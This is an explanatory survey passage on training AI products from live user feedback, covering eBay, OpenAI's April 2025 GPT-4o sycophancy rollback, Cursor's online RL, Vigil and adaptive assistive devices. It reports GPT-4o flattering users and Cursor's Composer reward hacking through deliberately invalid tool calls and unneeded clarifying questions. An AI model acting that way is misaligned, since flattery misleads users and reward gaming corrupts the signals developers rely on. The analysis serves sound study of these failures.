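After an instruction changes, the developer can test whether the old one still has any effect. A real task is a better test than a direct question, because the assistant may correctly say that courier invoices belong under "deliveries" and still file the next one under "transport".

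## Records from products whose models were changed by live feedback

Most of the experiments described so far used simulated customers or paid participants. A few companies have published what happened when they updated their models using feedback from their own customers. These accounts cover real tasks and far more people, but the companies decide what to measure and what to publish.

### Star ratings and search clicks at eBay

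In an early example, eBay translated English product titles into Spanish and let shoppers rate each translation from one to five stars. *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) reports on about 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles. Half of the titles had five stars.

The shoppers' ratings had little to do with translation quality. Three bilingual annotators re-rated 1,000 of the translations, and their average scores did not correlate with the shoppers' scores (−0.05). The annotators also agreed poorly with one another, so stars may be a bad scale for such titles no matter who gives them. Three other annotators reviewed 2,000 of the shoppers' ratings and agreed with only 42%, mostly the high ones. Shoppers gave one star to a title for bean seeds that annotators scored at 4.66. The shoppers may have been judging the photograph, the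 product or the purchase instead of the translation.

The researchers then trained a translation model in several ways on eBay's logs. The table shows BLEU scores, which measure from 0 to 100 how closely a translation's wording matches a reference translation.

| Training | BLEU |
|---|---|
| No training on product titles | 28.38 |
| Star ratings as rewards | 28.19 |
| The same ratings, shuffled at random | 28.19 |
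| Five-star translations as examples to copy | 34.35 |
| Randomly chosen translations as examples | 34.16 |
| All translations from the search logs as examples | 34.39 |
| The same, with a reward for using the shopper's words | 34.52 |

Real star ratings worked no better as rewards than shuffled ones. The model improved by about six points when it was trained to copy logged translations, but selecting those translations by their ratings made no significant difference. The gain came mainly from exposure to product titles, which the model had never trained on. In the WildChat experiments, too, rewriting random answers helped as much as rewriting the ones users had criticised.

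Clicks were more useful. When a shopper searched in Spanish, eBay translated the query into English, found matching products and translated their titles into Spanish. If the shopper clicked on a title, training rewarded the words in it that also appeared in the query. One shopper searched for "candado bicicleta" (bicycle lock) and clicked on a title that used "cerradura", another word for a lock. The reward favoured "candado", the shopper's word.

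After this training, translated titles contained 68% of the words in shoppers' queries, compared with 63% after training on the same logs without the reward. General translation quality improved much less, and the measure that improved most was the one that training rewarded. Still, the query is good evidence because the shopper typed it before seeing the translation and chose the words for her own reasons. Kreutzer and colleagues trained only on logs from an older system and left regular updates of the live product for later.

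### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI used customer reactions to train a model that hundreds of millions of people were using. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had released five major updates to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, in about a year. For each update, it trained the model on good example replies, then used reinforcement learning with reward signals for whether a reply was correct, helpful, safe and liked by users.

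The April 2025 update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with more recent data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how OpenAI chose a version of ChatGPT to release. The New York Times investigation draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many candidates and kept the few that scored best on intelligence and safety. They then compared these in A/B tests, which give different versions to different users. A version that staff called HH did best. Users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back every day.

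The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off. Three employees told the reporters that the team had set up a chat channel to discuss its sycophancy, the habit of flattering people and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI gives a milder account, in which testers were uneasy about tone and style but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. Both accounts agree that OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process and released the update because the A/B results were good.

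The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained about absurd praise. When one of them jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

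The restored version, called GG, came from late March and had a similar problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. A rollback doesn't fix problems that the restored version already has. If OpenAI had measured sycophancy only against GG, it could have missed the increase that had already happened by March, so developers need an older reference version.

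The reporters also found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. The April update, HH, can't account for all of these cases, because it was in general use for only a few days and Altman had received the first worrying emails in March.

### How a useful signal tipped the balance

OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The company believes that the changes, taken together, weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It has not published how it weighted the signals, but invented numbers can show how this might happen. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan, and two reward signals score the possible replies from 0 to 1.

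| Reply | Primary signal | Thumbs signal |
|---|---|---|
| Honest criticism | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Flattery | 0.6 | 0.9 |

If the thumbs signal has weight a and the primary signal has weight 1 − a, honest criticism scores 0.8 − 0.3a and flattery scores 0.6 + 0.3a. Flattery scores higher when a is above one third. At a weight of 0.2, honest criticism still scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66, so testing the thumbs signal alone at that weight would not reveal a problem.

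Suppose the same update contains a second change that also favours agreeable replies with a weight of 0.2. It would pass its own test too. But together the two changes have a weight of 0.4, and flattery scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68. Training then makes flattery more likely, although neither change would have done so alone. Developers therefore have to test the combined update for the behaviour that the primary signal was controlling.

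The people who press the buttons are also not typical of all users. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, warns that they are self-selected and may rate unusual conversations. In its samples, 76% of the ratings from October 2024 and 73% of those from November were positive, but most of the feedback that WildChat users wrote in their messages was negative. A developer that trains on button presses therefore gets much more favourable feedback than one that reads what users write next.

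OpenAI's diagnosis is plausible, but nobody outside the company has tested it. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In a longer post, it named the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal but called this an early assessment. It also said that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that this happens in general. Neither post includes an experiment that removes one change at a time.

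Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post named after OpenAI's, was surprised that the company had apparently not used the thumbs data this way before. But The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* reports that OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o updates on millions of comparisons in which users chose between two slightly different answers.

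### Whether OpenAI kept its promises

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases, give hands-on testing more weight, and block a release over a behavioural problem even if the A/B results were good. It also promised to announce small updates, explain their known limitations and, in some cases, let volunteers try a new version early.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that August, is good evidence that the company introduced the tests. It gives sycophancy scores on a fixed set of messages, where lower is better. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's standard model scored 0.052. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI was now measuring sycophancy with both kinds of test, which had failed to detect it in April.

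OpenAI used a sycophancy score as a reward when it trained GPT-5. If the same grader produced the training and test scores, the model may partly have learned to score well with that grader, and the test would overstate how much sycophancy fell. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* added tests, including one for emotional reliance, and compared the August and October versions of the default model.

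Outside studies also suggest that ChatGPT's behaviour improved, though they can't show whether OpenAI followed the process it had promised. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, from October 2026, describes a study from City University of New York and King's College London in which GPT-5.2 was substantially safer than GPT-4o. Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence.

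OpenAI has also announced small updates. Its release notes for 10 February 2026 describe a more measured tone in GPT-5.2 Instant. In the 28 May entry of its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI said GPT-5.5 Instant had become easier to read and more natural. It also announced there that users would lose a writing feature, but the entry mentions no weaknesses in the model's behaviour, so it only partly meets the promise to explain limitations.

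The promise to block bad releases is much harder to check because outsiders rarely hear about versions a company holds back. OpenAI's record before April is a reason for caution. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* points out that the company had already promised "rigorous measurement" when it released the update without a sycophancy test.

Commercial pressure also continued. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told employees the safer model wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Daily use was one of the measures on which HH had done well.

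Users' attachment to GPT-4o made it hard to withdraw. OpenAI tried to replace the model in August 2025, but so many users objected that the company restored access for paying subscribers. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. The Decoder reports that shortly before then, a California judge had decided to consolidate 13 lawsuits over harm to ChatGPT users.

### Cursor's two training loops

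Cursor, which makes a code editor, updates its models much more often than OpenAI updated GPT-4o. It first trained a model on users' live reactions for Tab, a feature that suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, so Cursor has plenty of evidence about which suggestions people want.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

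0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on jumps to other places in the code.

This form of reinforcement learning needs examples from the version it is about to change, because older examples come from a different model. Cursor therefore releases a checkpoint, collects reactions to it and trains the next one, a cycle that takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

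The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If both changes are relative, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. The benefit was fewer interruptions. For example, if programmers had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 30 of 79, and rejections would fall from 70 to 49. The acceptance rate measures whether programmers wanted the suggestions, but not whether the accepted code was correct.

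Composer, Cursor's coding agent, handles larger tasks by reading files, running commands and editing code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, described its training loop in March 2026. Cursor had trained Composer mainly in simulated coding environments, where the person giving instructions is harder to simulate than the computer. Live training uses real users instead of simulated ones.

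Cursor starts each cycle by collecting billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from conversations with the current checkpoint. It turns users' responses into rewards and uses them to update all the model's weights. It then tests the new checkpoint, including on its own CursorBench, and releases it if the results are not significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours. Each update needs a large batch of conversations because the rewards are noisy.

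In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits remained in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and replies arrived 10.3% faster. The post reporting these tests doesn't give the number of users, the starting rates or the error margins, so outsiders can't judge how large or certain the gains were.

### How Composer avoided bad rewards

Composer also learned two ways to score well without doing what Cursor wanted, which is called reward hacking. The first involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally left examples with invalid tool calls out of the training data, so these examples never received a negative reward. Composer therefore began to make invalid calls deliberately when it was likely to fail at a task.

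Cursor left examples with broken calls out of training, so training made failed attempts less likely but never did the same to broken calls. On difficult tasks, broken calls could therefore replace real attempts. Cursor fixed this by including broken calls as negative examples. It did not explain in its post how the team discovered the problem.

In the second case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, which was harder to recognise as a problem because such questions are often useful. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. A flaw in the reward meant that asking never became a worse option than editing. Without a correction, the share of replies with edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise that share, but hasn't published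 the new formula.

Tab's training had also rewarded restraint. Tab could avoid a penalty by doing nothing, and Cursor wanted it to make fewer suggestions. But its reward set a point at which making a suggestion became better than staying silent. A developer that gives inaction a reward of zero therefore has to decide how much inaction users want, and then check whether the model stays near that level.

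### Real users as a check on reward hacking

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training, but also harder for a model to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. They argue that real users are less forgiving because they want to get things done, so each attempted hack becomes a bug report. If the reward captures what users want, a higher reward must mean a better model.

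The GPT-4o case shows how much depends on that last condition. Many users liked the model's flattery, so it did not have to be hidden from them. Their ratings helped cause the problem, and the A/B test, which also relied on their preferences and return visits, favoured the flattering version. More data of the same kind would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong choice.

The argument has some support, because users did expose HH within days of its release, though they did it by complaining in public. Public complaints can reveal a problem that the reward misses, but they are much less reliable when the behaviour is subtle than when it is as obvious as praise for a soggy cereal cafe. GG had also been too sycophantic, yet it stayed in service for about a month before HH replaced it, and OpenAI then brought GG back.

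Users have more chances to notice a failure in code, because a broken command produces no result and a bad edit may crash the program. Cursor still discovered the unnecessary questions by monitoring how often Composer edited code, not through the rewards it derived from users' reactions. Some coding errors, such as security flaws, can also go unnoticed for months, and the training loop would count those edits as successes.

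User feedback on Composer may improve as its tasks get longer. Users currently respond within about an hour of an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work for hours before returning to the user, which would make feedback rarer but let users judge a complete result. This would help only with faults that users can see by the time the agent returns.

### A support agent that learns from human analysts

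Vigil is an AI assistant on Volcano Engine, the cloud platform of the Chinese technology company ByteDance. It learns mainly from experts rather than customers. When the first automated assistant can't solve a customer's problem, a human analyst joins the chat. Liu, He and Zhang (2026) describe in *Help Without Being Asked* how Vigil follows this conversation and answers questions within its area without waiting for a request.

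Vigil stores what it learns in an external memory. If it can't answer a question, it waits for the analyst to answer it, then saves the solution as a question-and-answer pair. It also saves material from documents that analysts share in the chat. When a customer or analyst presses "Accept" on one of Vigil's own answers, it can save that answer too.

The designers deliberately left out a button for rejecting answers. They found that people rejected answers for very different reasons, from a factual mistake to a broken link, and that dissatisfied users often gave no feedback at all. Early versions relied only on explicit feedback and discarded correct information because nobody had formally accepted it.

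When nobody accepts an answer from Vigil, a language model compares it with the rest of the conversation. The model keeps the stored information if the analyst gave a similar answer, deletes it if the information was unsuitable, and updates it if details were missing. In one case, Vigil learned that an upload error came from the way a file name was encoded. It suggested the same solution to a second customer, whose error came from a bug in one version of a software kit. The model then added this condition to the stored entry.

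Learning this way can be fast. In June 2025, Vigil could not help a customer whose service had stopped after a machine failed. It saved an analyst's workaround and suggested it to another customer with the same problem later that day. Such advice can become outdated quickly, but Vigil removes it only after using it in another conversation and reviewing the result.

Between March 2025 and January 2026, Vigil followed 131,433 support conversations and gave 136,234 answers. Its developers measured accuracy on 300 conversations without sensitive data, using a language model as the judge. The table shows results for two of the seven models they tested. ByteDance uses one of them, Seed-1.6, in the live product.

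| Version | Seed-1.6 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Language model without Vigil's learning system | 15.4% | 38.9% |
| Learning, but no review of unaccepted answers | 40.9% | 53.7% |
| Full system | 59.1% | 62.4% |

The learning system helped a lot, and so did the review. But the model in the first row had none of the knowledge that Vigil had collected, so the comparison can't show whether learning from conversations works better than a support database that people maintain by hand. The full system still gave wrong answers 41% of the time. If that rate applied to all its answers, about 56,000 were wrong. An analyst was present to correct them, so this error rate is less dangerous than it would be for an assistant working alone.

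The review also has a weakness, because Vigil treats its answer as correct if the conversation moves on without mentioning the topic again. A customer may stay silent because the answer solved her problem or because she ignored the answer. Kongsilp's version 3 judge took a more cautious approach and learned nothing from silence. Vigil's evidence would be stronger if it used only cases where the analyst had answered the same question.

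### Which assistants learn from conversations, and how often

Companies use users' data in very different ways. The table summarises what the developers have said about their own products.

| Product | What changes | How often |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's default model | The model's weights | Five major updates from May 2024 to early May 2025; no fixed schedule |
| GPT-5's router | The component that chooses which model answers | "Continuously", with no stated interval |
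| Cursor Tab | The model's weights | Every 1.5 to 2 hours during the training described above |
| Composer | The model's weights | As often as every five hours |
| Vigil | External memory | As new support conversations provide answers |

OpenAI lists information from users among GPT-5's training data. GPT-5 also has a router that sends each request to either a fast model or one that reasons for longer. OpenAI trained the router on signals such as when users switched models and which replies they preferred. A product can therefore change between announced releases even when the models that write its answers stay the same.

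Release notes give the dates of model updates but little information about how the models were trained, and they don't make clear how much of each update came from users' conversations. For example, OpenAI wrote in 2026 that GPT-5.3 Instant "directly reflects user feedback", which could mean that employees read complaints and changed their goals, or that they trained the model on the complaints.

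According to Cursor's *Composer 2.5*, that version started from the same open model as Composer 2, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Restarting from that model may discard some of what Composer learned from its users through live training, including any bad habits.

For Claude, *Who's in Charge?* shows only that Anthropic keeps ratings from the thumbs buttons longer than ordinary conversations. The study used these ratings to look for trends over time. A company can store ratings for research without training on them, so keeping them is not evidence that Claude learns from each one.

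Cursor called its approach to Tab unusual. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain wrote that most other providers train on fixed datasets or use paid raters, then release a named model every few months. Cursor has a commercial interest in looking different, but OpenAI's five updates in about a year fit this description. Most ChatGPT users have therefore been using a model that stays fixed for weeks at a time, although ChatGPT's memory and router may change between updates.

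### The limits of companies' own A/B results

An A/B test can provide strong evidence because it assigns users to versions at random and runs the versions at the same time. With enough users, differences between the groups come from the versions, not from the people or the season. The strength of the evidence also depends heavily on what the company reports.

*Training Agents to Evolve with Their Harness* (2026) describes a test on Taobao Live, a Chinese shopping service where digital avatars present products. Almost two million visitors took part, and those who saw the new system viewed more product pages. The paper gives no error margins or p-values, so readers can't check how likely such a difference would be by chance. The test also compared two complete systems, so it doesn't show which component produced the gain. The researchers decline to claim a long-term effect.

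*SERM* (2026) gives more detail about a search model that improves itself using large numbers of queries. In its A/B test, negative feedback fell by 1.21% (p = 0.0001), so chance is an unlikely explanation. The share of users who returned within 14 days rose by 0.0359% (p = 0.0278). That p-value is below the usual 5% limit, but the paper reports four measures. The Bonferroni correction described earlier would lower the limit to 1.25%, and the retention result would not pass.

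Cursor published no p-values for Composer's reported 2.28% increase in edits that remained in the code, but chance is probably not the main concern. If 80% of edits had remained before and the increase is relative, the new rate would be about 81.8%. Detecting that change at 5% significance and 80% power would take around 7,300 independent edits with each version, a small number for a product of Cursor's size. It is harder to interpret an edit that remains, because the programmer may have approved it or may not have read it.

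OpenAI's A/B test seems to have measured correctly that users liked HH, but it couldn't reveal the flattery as a fault, no matter how many users it included, because nobody had chosen to measure sycophancy. The test was also too short to show how a flattering assistant affects someone who talks to it for months. To answer such questions, a company would need to follow some users for longer and have independent reviewers judge a random sample of conversations.

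The published cases are also a selective sample. Cursor described two hacks after it had fixed them, and OpenAI explained its April update after the flattery had become public. Companies can't report failures that nobody noticed, and they have little reason to report those they fixed quietly. So nobody can use these cases to estimate how often learning from live feedback makes a product worse.

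## Trials with disabled users of aids that adapt to one person

An aid that adapts to one disabled person has only that person's feedback to learn from, whereas Cursor and eBay could pool feedback from very large numbers of people. Trials of such aids are small, often with a single participant, but some follow that person for a year or more.

### Why a fixed model stops fitting

Many disabled people speak or move in ways that are rare in a general model's training data. People with dysarthria, for example, have unclear speech because of damage to the parts of the nervous system that control the speech muscles. *Adapting Foundation ASR Models to Dysarthric Speech* (Huber, Kernahan and Waibel, 2026) tested Whisper, a widely used speech recogniser, on a German speaker with severe dysarthria. Whisper's word error rate was 128%. This rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided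 by the number of words spoken, so it can exceed 100% if the system adds enough words that were not spoken.

A model that fits a user at first may fit less well later. A brain-computer interface uses a model called a decoder to turn brain activity into text or cursor movements. Fan, Hahn and colleagues (2023), in *Plug-and-Play Stability for Intracortical Brain-Computer Interfaces*, explain that the signals from electrodes inside the brain drift because the electrodes move and wear out and the neurons themselves change. These changes can take minutes or days. Prosthetic hands have a similar problem. Montgomery, Allen and Elbasiouny (2021), in *Adaptive Neural Decoder for Prosthetic Hand Control*, call the rapid decline of the hands' control systems a major barrier to everyday use.

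Some systems need much less updating. *Stable Decoding from a Speech BCI Enables Control* (Luo, Angrick and colleagues, 2023) describes a person with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, who used a speech interface for three months without recalibration. The interface recognised only six commands, according to the review *Current status and future prospects of brain–computer interfaces*. A system that distinguishes six commands can probably tolerate more drift than one that chooses among all the words of a language.

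### Feedback from users who cannot easily check or correct

People who use these aids can't always tell when something has gone wrong. A deaf person whose phone fails to announce a doorbell may never learn that it rang, and a blind person filming her keys can't see whether they are in the picture. Users of a powered leg may not feel that it has misread their muscle signals, according to the review *Myoelectric control of robotic lower limb prostheses*. Even if they do, they can't tell which muscle to use differently, because they don't know how the system interprets the signals.

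Other users can see an error but find it slow to correct. One man in the trials below typed about six words a minute with a head-controlled mouse, so retyping a ten-word sentence would have taken him more than a minute and a half. In the rule for when to ask, the burden of each question, q, is very high for such a user, so designers look for feedback that takes a single tap or glance.

### A speech implant that learned from its user's ratings

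*An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* (Card, Wairagkar and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial with a man in his forties who had ALS. He had no functional use of his arms or legs, and strangers could not understand his speech. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speech. As he tried to speak, a decoder estimated the intended speech sound every 80 milliseconds, and language models assembled the sounds into sentences. On the second day of use, the system got 90.2% of words right from a vocabulary of 125,000. By the fifteenth session it got 97.5% right and stayed at about that level for more than eight months after surgery. These figures come from a task in which he tried to say sentences shown on a screen, so the researchers knew what he meant to say.

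In free conversation, only the participant knew what he meant to say. After each sentence, he could use an eye tracker to mark whether the text was right. A confirmed sentence pairs his brain signals with the words he intended, so it can serve as a training example without a separate exercise. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on the same man, states that the team trained later decoders on these confirmed sentences as well as the copied ones.

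On the 29 days in the first study when he used the system only for his own purposes, he asked to recalibrate it only three times. Each time, he copied twenty sentences, which took about seven and a half minutes. An analysis of the recordings suggested that the decoder could stay accurate for at least twenty days with no new training data, and for several months with continuous updates.

The follow-up covers more than 3,800 hours of use at home over nearly two years. During this time the decoder updated itself in the background:

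1. It waited until he had produced five or six new sentences that day.
2. It assigned each new sentence at random, with a 67% chance of going into training and a 33% chance of going into a test set.
3. It trained on batches that mixed the current day's sentences with those from three earlier days, to limit forgetting.
4. It adopted the new checkpoint only if the checkpoint did better on the test sentences.

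Unlike Kongsilp's shopping assistant, this decoder had to pass a test before an update took effect. But the updates relied on correctly decoded sentences, so a version could pass without improving on the kind of sentence that usually failed.

The participant communicated 183,060 sentences. By his own ratings, the decoder got 53% of them completely right, he corrected another 13%, and 26% were mostly right. On an average day of use he produced about 410 sentences and corrected about 50. He rated nearly all of them, but in answers published in a supplement to *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (2026), he told the researchers that he switched the rating off three or four times a week, for instance when he had to speak quickly in an emergency.

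He also said that when he opened the correction screen, he could fully correct the sentence only 30% to 40% of the time, and that he usually skipped sentences that had gone badly wrong. The system was therefore least likely to learn from its worst errors. He had begun to check every sentence with a single mistake after the researchers told him how important this was. Someone who buys a finished product might never be told.

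Card and colleagues credit the background updates with making the decoder more accurate and stable, but the results at home don't isolate the updates' effect. The team switched to a better decoder around day 600 after surgery. The brain signals were also fairly stable across eighteen months, so a frozen decoder might have lost less accuracy than in other trials. On day 412, when the participant had been using the system without researchers present for more than four months, the team fixed a major bug in the background calibration, and accuracy rose immediately.

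### Using a language model's corrections as labels

Fan and colleagues tested a decoder that turned activity in a man's motor cortex into letters as he imagined writing by hand. The man was 69 and had a spinal cord injury. About once a month for 403 days, he copied sentences from a screen, some with a frozen decoder and some with one that updated itself after every sentence.

He gave no feedback. A language model corrected the decoder's text, and the system treated the corrected text as the right answer. If the decoder produced "a glass of watex", the language model would probably change the last word to "water", and the system would use the brain signals behind the "x" as an example of an "r". The researchers later replayed the recorded brain signals to test other methods on the same sentences. The table shows word error rates.

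| Decoder | Live sessions | Replayed recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 26.5% | 23.2% |
| Frozen, with new signals statistically aligned to old ones | – | 23.0% |
| Updated with the language model's text | 6.2% | 3.7% |
| Updated with the true sentences | – | 2.1% |

The live comparison had a small flaw, because he usually used the frozen decoder first and so had practiced more that day by the time he used the updated one. The replayed recordings largely remove this concern. He waited about nine seconds for each update, and about ten sentences were enough to recover most of the lost accuracy.

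Hancock and colleagues' chatbot and Kongsilp's self-judging assistant had done badly when they learned from their own output. In the handwriting trial, however, a separate language model supplied information the decoder lacked about which English sentences are likely. When Fan and colleagues removed the language model and trained the decoder on its own raw text, 19.2% of letters were wrong instead of 4.8%.

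The same knowledge could cause errors when someone says something unusual. A language model might change a rare surname into a common word, and the decoder would then learn the wrong letters from the update. The participant copied sentences from a standard collection, so the trial did not test this in free writing. The man with the speech implant thought most of his completely wrong sentences came from his "obsession about trying to get the exact right word", so the risk may be greatest when the user cares most about exact wording.

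Poor labels also limit how far a decoder can recover. When Fan and colleagues deliberately put errors into the labels, the updated decoder's errors rose almost in proportion. *ALIGN* (2026) warns that if a speech interface has gone unused for months and drifted badly, its first attempts may be too inaccurate for the language model to repair, and a few prompted sentences would be safer.

Later work reduced the computation needed for updates and extended the idea to cursors. *Time-Masked Transformers with Lightweight Test-Time Adaptation for Neural Speech Decoding* (2025) describes a version that makes one small adjustment per sentence, in about 18 milliseconds, and stores no earlier data. *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces* describes a method for cursors, which produce no sentences for a language model to correct. The method infers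 which target the person was moving towards and uses that as the label. In a month-long test with one user, it worked better than statistical alignment. In recordings spanning five years, the alignment methods appeared to build up errors.

### Personalised recognition of atypical speech

People who can still speak don't need surgery, but they may have to record a lot of speech. Huber and colleagues' participant read fairy tales aloud for 92 hours, at home and with long breaks. The researchers retrained Whisper on these recordings and put it into a phone app. When the app transcribed something wrong, the speaker could correct the text and send it back with the recording. This produced 4,446 corrected recordings averaging about seven seconds, or 8.8 hours of speech.

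| Speech used for training | Word errors, fairy tales | Word errors, corrected everyday speech |
|---|---|---|
| None | 128.4% | 109.7% |
| 1.4 hours of reading | 15.8% | 38.0% |
| 22.5 hours of reading | 10.7% | 16.1% |
| All the reading set aside for training (89.8 hours) | – | 7.8% |
| The same, plus the corrections | 9.7% | – |

The first hour and a half of training speech removed most of the errors. Another 76 hours beyond the first 22.5 lowered the error rate on fairy tales by only one percentage point but halved the errors in everyday speech. Anyone testing only on text like the training text would therefore have had reason to stop too early.

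The 7.8% came from a model that had trained only on reading, so it doesn't measure the benefit of learning from corrections. The researchers couldn't fairly test the final model on the corrections because it had trained on them, and they would have had to set some aside to measure what the corrections added. Adapters made 15% to 39% more errors than full retraining on the same amount of speech, perhaps because such a small set of weights couldn't adjust to a voice so different from Whisper's original training data.

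Few people could read aloud for 92 hours, and other researchers have tried to reduce the amount of recording needed. *Improved Dysarthric Speech to Text Conversion via TTS Personalization* (2025) used a few minutes of a Hungarian speaker's voice to build a speech generator, which then produced more training examples. In *The Universal Personalizer*, Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) avoid training a model for each person. Their recogniser receives a few examples of the user's speech with each request, much as an assistant with an external memory reads its notes. On one collection of atypical speech, it got 13.9% of words wrong, compared with 17.5% for models that did not adapt to the speaker.

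Nadrchal, Swain and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker*, made recording more engaging by staging conversations. Their Czech participant breathes through an opening in the windpipe, and untrained listeners can't understand the speaker at all. Training on 33 hours of this speech, along with standard and simulated speech, halved the share of wrong characters compared with the original Whisper model. The system also recognised isolated phrases better than the speaker's own assistants did on average, which is a useful comparison because they are the people the speaker would otherwise rely on.

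### Sounds and objects taught by deaf and blind users

Apps that announce sounds to deaf people usually recognise a fixed list of sounds, such as sirens and door knocks. In 2023, Do and colleagues presented AdaptiveSound, which let deaf and hard-of-hearing people correct the recogniser so that it adapted to their surroundings. In a 21-day trial of a newer system, *UbiHearo* (2026), five deaf or hard-of-hearing people could press a "dislike" button during everyday use, and four of them also taught the system a sound of their own.

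| Sound | Recognised before teaching | Recognised after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Campus chime | 0 of 22 | 23 of 23 |
| Television at home | 0 of 30 | 25 of 34 |
| Microwave | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Cash register | 0 of 64 | 32 of 36 |

Together, the four went from 0 of 119 to 83 of 96, or 86%. A change this large is unlikely to be due to chance, although the microwave result is based on six events. The counts include only sounds that occurred, not false alarms, which would matter to someone who gets up each time the phone reports the microwave. A "dislike" button suits false alarms better than missed sounds, because the user gets no report to dislike when the phone misses a sound.

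Hearing people can check both kinds of error. *ProtoSound* (Jain, 2022) describes an app that learns a new sound from a few recordings. In a trial, 19 hearing people used it in 56 places and rated its accuracy. This measured the recogniser more reliably, but it couldn't show how well deaf people would make the recordings, for example whether they would notice that a passing lorry had drowned out the kettle they were trying to record.

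Blind users teach these aids by filming objects. *ORBIT* (2021) is a collection of phone videos that blind and low-vision people made of things they wanted an app to find, such as keys or a white cane. It is meant to help researchers build recognisers that learn a personal object from a few examples. The participants named the objects themselves and filmed them alone and among other things. *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (2025) reused 1,069 of the clips, from 51 people, with a typical length of 20 seconds. That is about 21 clips, or seven minutes of filming, per person, not counting the time spent placing the objects and finding the camera angle.

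Videos filmed by blind people are a harder and fairer test than tidy photographs, because the object may be blurred or partly out of the picture. But a recogniser's score on stored videos doesn't show how much it helps at home, because the people who filmed them couldn't respond to its mistakes by filming the object again and seeing whether that helped. The ORBIT paper suggests using its video collection to study continual learning, with new objects added over time, which would at least test whether a recogniser forgets earlier ones.

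### When the user and the device both learn

A person also gets better at using an aid. Merel, Pianto and colleagues (2015), in *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, use the term "co-adaptation" for a user learning to control a system while the system learns the user's signals. They prove that, under their assumptions, co-adaptation can't do better than the best possible fixed decoder combined with the best possible learning by the user. In practice, nobody knows the best decoder on the first day, and it may not stay the best if the signals drift.

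In some prosthetic hands, sensors on the skin pick up activity in the remaining arm muscles, and software matches the pattern to a movement such as a grip. Krasoulis, Vijayakumar and Nazarpour (2019), in *Effect of User Practice on Prosthetic Finger Control*, cite evidence that people adapt to such software and perform better with experience. *The LET Procedure for Prosthetic Myocontrol* describes an experiment in which participants followed a moving target on a screen. The participants were probably changing their muscle signals to suit the system, and the researchers said they could not tell how much this improved the results. They also warned that pushing amputees towards unnatural signals might cause phantom-limb pain.

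It is hard to tell how much each cause contributed to an improvement. For example, suppose a woman's prosthetic hand succeeds in 60% of grips in her first week and 85% a month later, after several software updates.

| | Original software | Updated software |
|---|---|---|
| Her skill in the first week | 60% | 62% |
| Her skill after a month | 75% | 85% |

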